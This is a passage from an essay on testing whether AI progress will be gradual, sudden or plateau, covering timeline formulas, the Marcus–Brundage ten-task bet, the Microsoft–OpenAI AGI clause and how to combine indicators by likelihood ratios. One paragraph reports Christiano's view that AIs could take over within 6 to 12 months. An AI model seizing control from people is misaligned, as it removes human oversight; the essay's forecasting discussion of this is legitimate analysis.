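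Forecasters also influence one another directly. One of the August calculations assumes that AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and that an automated coder would make them *U* times as fast:

months until an automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo used *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and a doubling time of *d* = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give 15 months, or late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so his forecast is not fully independent of theirs.

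The date depends even more on the present speed-up, *u*. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for *u*. With a doubling time of five months, that value would put the date in spring 2030.

Relying on one measurement has badly misled forecasters before. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an influential earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated, mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task, that AI algorithms were improving by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Any number of forecasters using the same paper would have repeated the error.

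### Forecasts of when and forecasts of how gradually

A forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon is evidence against a long plateau, if it adds information beyond what the data already provide. It doesn't show that the transition is gradual, because AI could reach human level in 2028 through a series of widely used intermediate systems or through one unexpected leap.

When forecasters do address the speed of the transition, their answers often conflict. *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, a 2022 Metaculus essay, compared answers to related questions. Asked directly, forecasters expected superintelligence about 7 or 14 months after AGI by the easier of two definitions, depending on the question. They expected that AGI in 2042, which would put superintelligence at about 2043. Yet they expected AGI by the harder definition 14 years later, even though superintelligence would already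 satisfy that definition. Their economic forecasts implied an even slower transition, because they did not expect world growth to average more than 10% a year over a decade until 2131. Different people may have answered the different questions, which would explain some of the inconsistency.

Measurements of ordinary work provide better evidence about whether the transition is gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. The success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. AI improved on many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

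If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. That projection assumes a smooth trend, so only the past data are evidence that the trend is smooth. Those data also provide little evidence about work that is hard to reduce to a short written task.

The AI Futures Project forecasts much faster progress. If AI goes from failing most freelance projects in mid-2026 to automating all white-collar work before 2028, the economy will have little time to respond to the systems in between. That would be close to a sudden transition in calendar time. A very early arrival date therefore counts somewhat against the version of the gradual claim in which each system has visible effects before the next one arrives.

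Christiano's latest forecast shows that how soon human-level machine intelligence arrives is a separate question from how gradual the transition is. He has long argued that takeoff will be gradual, yet Mowshowitz reports that he now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, the takeover would come before world output had doubled within a four-year period, which Kokotajlo warned in 2020 could happen.

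## Setting the criteria in advance and combining them

People with opposite views about AI often interpret the same results as support for their own view. A test can prevent this if the people running it set the criteria before the results come in. They also need a rule for combining several indicators, because no single indicator distinguishes between all three hypotheses.

### What a fair test needs

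Each criterion needs a date and a wording that two people would apply in the same way. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra scored forecasts made in January 2026, including one that AIs would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, Cotra at first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look the result was ambiguous. A list of journals and a rule about how much of the proof had to come from the AI would have left less room for doubt.

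The judge should have nothing to gain from the verdict. Jensen Huang of Nvidia does not meet this requirement, although Fortune (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency executive called him the "most credible referee" after Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

Neutral judges make mistakes too. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes growing evidence that some apparent plateaus come from judges' errors or the limits of measurement. If judges wrongly reject 15% of good work, a perfect AI scores 85% and no later model can score higher. Testers can detect this by including professionals' work without telling the judges, since it would top out at about the same score.

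The hypotheses must also predict different outcomes. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, two forecasters who expected slow progress bet against a list of achievements. The list included benchmark scores and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed without breaking any. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a forecasting question about the bet, the two offered even odds that at most one event on the list would happen by the start of 2026. Such a bet tests how fast AI is improving but is a much weaker test of what kind of transition is underway.

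Finally, developers must not be able to train for the test. Testers can keep the tasks private and write new ones for each round. If a model completes 70% of the old tasks but only 50% of equally hard new ones, the old tasks have probably leaked. Testers should also fix the budget and the software around the model beforehand, because changing only the software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 98.6%.

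### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed to bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus doubts that generative AI will lead to general intelligence. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects rapid progress and bet that AI would reach that threshold. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and the winner chooses which charity gets the loser's money. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (10 ÷ 11). Forecasters gave him 17%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

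A panel that both men accept will decide the result, which may take months. The panel must judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody has built a system for it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The bet excludes physical work.

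Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels below follow the order of their list. The last column is a rough reading of public results, which the judges might interpret differently.

| Task | Human level | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Unproven; vision is still a weak ability |
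| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Unproven, though models handle text better than pictures |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unproven; judges would have to check every fact |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Partly shown by GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and turn-based |
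| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Unproven; one invented case would spoil a brief |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Partly shown by success on week-long software tasks, but only about half the time |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient | Unproven, and largely a matter of taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | Unproven, and largely a matter of taste |
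| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries that change a field | Most proficient | Partly shown by the Navier–Stokes proof, though people chose the problem |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Most proficient | Partly shown by GPT-6 Astra's help in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof |

Marcus himself has counted very few successes. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, quotes his first reaction to Astra's release, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Replying to Huang a few days later, he said Astra met only one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*. *2025 in AI predictions* lists his earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025.

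The proof task shows how much work it takes to write a precise criterion. It originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading, though they had still not said how many pages to allow. They suggested testing an AI on 20 papers and requiring 20 successes. An AI that formalises each paper correctly 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰).

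The bet's main weakness as a test of human-level intelligence is that it requires eight successes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. An AI that did all six of the easier tasks and formalised the proofs would still be one short. To win the bet for Brundage, it would also have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Very few people could do any of these, so an AI could do most human professions and still fall short of eight.

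Forrester also complains that Marcus helped develop another definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to these tasks. This objection is weaker, because the bet predates that definition.

A single verdict at the end of 2027 wouldn't show whether the transition was gradual or sudden, because eight successes could come one at a time over three years or all together in the last month. The bet would help to distinguish the two if the judges also recorded when each task first became feasible.

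### Newman's rules for milestones

Steve Newman, writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, argued that a good milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, and should matter to the course of AI or its effects. It should also measure the ability of interest directly, because a proxy that works for people, such as the bar exam, may not work for machines.

Newman noticed that forecasters had been too optimistic about self-driving cars, a real-world task, but too pessimistic about many artificial tests, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. If he is right, benchmark scores will tend to improve sooner than the ability to do useful work, so a fair test needs to measure both.

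A milestone also shouldn't have degenerate solutions, which satisfy its wording but miss its purpose. The milestone "an AI publishes a book" was met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced 120 pages of mostly nonsensical prose and verse. People were interested in the book only because a computer had written it. Similarly, if the milestone were getting changes accepted into open-source software, an AI could meet it by correcting spelling mistakes.

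Newman prefers measures that can take many values to pass-or-fail tests, since they show partial progress. He suggests, for example, measuring the percentage of requests on a freelance marketplace that an AI can fulfil, but recognized that the requests would change as AI improved. If an AI can do 30 of every 100 jobs on offer and clients soon stop posting those 30, its success rate on the rest is zero. If a new model can then do half of the remaining 70, the measured rate jumps to 50%, then falls back to zero as clients stop posting those jobs too. AI's share of the original work has risen from 30% to 65%, but the measurements look like a plateau interrupted by a jump.

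Testers could avoid this by keeping the original mix of jobs and having people write new examples of each kind. Reusing the original examples would be easier, but their solutions might end up in training data. Newman also pointed out that the people who judge the work can't be held constant.

He also warns about counting achievements. A robot that beat human champions at skiing, then tennis, gymnastics and swimming might still be far from mastering every Olympic sport, because it would not yet have played in a team or grappled with an opponent. A list of tasks is therefore more informative if the tasks need different abilities. The bet's tasks overlap to some extent, since the film and novel tasks both test comprehension of stories.

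### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of AGI. From 2019, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

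In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had reached artificial general intelligence. In April 2026, new contract terms from Microsoft (2026) replaced this trigger with fixed dates.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
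| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not stated in the announcement |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |

The panel addressed the problem of a biased judge, but the announcement included no test for it to apply. The contract did define AGI, and in February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that neither the definition nor the verification process had changed. The two companies also had opposite interests in the result. If the payments had been a hypothetical $6 billion a year, each month's delay in verifying AGI would have been worth $500 million to Microsoft. Experts who had to name the month in which a gradual process reached AGI would have faced arguments from both companies' lawyers.

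The change is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of the hypotheses. The companies might have dropped the trigger because they thought AGI was close, because they thought it was far away, or because it was impractical to run a business around it. Microsoft cited greater predictability, which benefits both companies however AI develops.

The change did lower the financial stakes of saying that AGI had arrived, because no payment now depended on whether it had. The AGI Society notes that less than five months later, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The newsletter AI Snake Oil had argued in 2025 that a declaration of AGI is not an event anyone can act on. The original contract was an exception only because the two companies had written consequences for such a declaration into it.

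### Why the threshold blurs up close

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas with no single point at the centre. People can point towards a cloud from far away and understand one another, but pointing no longer helps once they are inside it.

Suppose AI meets the easiest definition of AGI in 2024 and the hardest in 2036. A forecast in 2000 that AGI was 30 years away would be right to within six years under any of the definitions. At the end of 2026, AI has met the easiest definition two years earlier and is about ten years from meeting the hardest. The gap is still 12 years, but people now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

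AI's uneven abilities widen the range of dates on which it meets different definitions of AGI. If AI had progressed from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate in everything at once, it would have met most definitions at about the same time. Toner points out that serious people declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

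Toner recommends naming the specific change that matters. One suggested milestone is AI research that needs no people, which could set off very rapid progress. Another is AI as adaptable as a person, which could cause large and permanent job losses. A third is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. These milestones are easier to identify than AGI, but each is still a single threshold, so a test of how the transition unfolds also needs measurements taken before the threshold is reached.

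### Criteria for the next two years

The table below covers the period to December 2028. The cut-offs are judgments, and anyone who disagrees with them should change them now rather than in 2028. Every row assumes that investment in AI continues and that companies keep releasing their best models. If releases stop, testers would need access to the unreleased models.

| Indicator | Gradual transition | Sudden transition | Plateau |
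|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Records stay within about six months of the trend, which may steepen or flatten | One model lands at least a year ahead, and does as well on new tests | Gains shrink towards zero for more than a year, with room left on the tests |
| Time horizon | Doubles every three to eight months, over many models | Grows more than tenfold from one leading model to the next | Less than doubles in two years, with many tasks still unsolved |
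| Weakest abilities, such as lasting memory | Improve in steps: days, then weeks, then months | Stay very weak, then reach human level in one system | Stay very weak through several generations |
| Paid freelance projects | Success passes 50% by the end of 2027, after results in between | Success stays below 25% for at least a year, then passes 80% within three months | Success stays below 25% throughout |
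| Open-ended work, judged blind | Experts accept a larger share each year | Experts reject nearly all of it, then accept most of it from one new system | Experts keep rejecting most of it |
| Pace of AI research | Stays between about 1.5 and 3 times its earlier level | Passes 3.5 times and keeps rising | Falls back towards its earlier level, even as AI does more of the work |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | Losses spread from beginners to experienced workers | Little change until after the jump | Losses level off once firms have adopted existing models |
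| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | AI masters them one or two at a time | AI masters five or more within a few months | The count stops rising before eight |

The table leaves out total economic output because all three hypotheses are compatible with ordinary growth until 2028. The employment row is also a weak test in the short run, since adoption would continue for some time after a plateau began.

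If no jump occurs by December 2028, a sudden transition could still happen later. Suppose supporters of the sudden hypothesis give a 40% chance of a jump within the two years. They then give a 60% chance of no jump, while the gradual hypothesis makes that almost certain, so seeing no jump would favour a gradual transition by only about 1.7 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.6). If supporters won't give any probability for the two years, the absence of a jump can't count against their view, but they also can't claim that the period supports it.

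### Combining the results

For each row, testers should write down in advance how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Suppose they want to compare a gradual transition with a plateau, and three results come in: the capability index stays on trend, AI revenue meets a target and the pace of AI research holds up. Considered separately, these have likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, the ratios multiply:

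3 × 2 × 2 = 12

Somebody who began with even odds would now give the gradual transition a probability of 92%.

But all three results might come from the same rise in spending on computation. More computation produces better models, lets companies serve more customers and allows researchers to run more experiments. To see what that does to the sum, suppose spending rises with a probability of 90% if the transition is gradual and 30% if AI is heading for a plateau. The index stays on trend exactly when spending rises. The other two targets each have a 65% chance of being met if spending rises and a 15% chance if it doesn't, whichever hypothesis is true. The probability of meeting the revenue target is then

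gradual: 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 60%

plateau: 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 30%

and the same goes for the research target. Each still has a ratio of 2 by itself, but the combined result is very different:

| Result | Gradual | Plateau | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index stays on trend | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Revenue target met | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Research target met | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| All three, if independent | 32.4% | 2.7% | 12 |
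| All three, if they share one cause | 38.0% | 12.7% | 3 |

The last row compares 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.65 with 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65. Once we know from the index that spending rose, the other two results are equally likely under both hypotheses and don't change the odds, so the probability of a gradual transition is 75% instead of 92%. Adding more indicators of the same kind wouldn't help, because evidence that depends only on spending can't favour a hypothesis more strongly than the rise in spending does.

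Real indicators usually fall somewhere in between. If the revenue and research results each keep a ratio of 1.4 after allowing for spending, the combined ratio is about 6 (3 × 1.4 × 1.4), which gives a probability of 85%. The practical rule is to take the results one at a time and ask how surprising each would be to someone who already knew the previous ones. Testers can also look for evidence of continued progress that spending can't explain, such as new models doing better open-ended work than old ones trained with the same amount of computation.

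The same results may hardly change the odds of a gradual transition relative to a sudden one. Heavy spending could lead to either, and a fast pace of research might be slightly more likely before a sudden transition. With invented ratios of 1.2 for the index, 1 for revenue and 0.8 for research, the odds would be multiplied by 0.96.

Testers also have to include every row they chose at the start. Suppose three results together favour a gradual transition by 3 to 1, but five other indicators each count slightly against it, with a ratio of 0.8. If those five are independent, their ratios multiply to 0.33, which almost exactly cancels the favourable evidence. Someone who reported only the three favourable results would make evenly balanced evidence look like clear support for a gradual transition.
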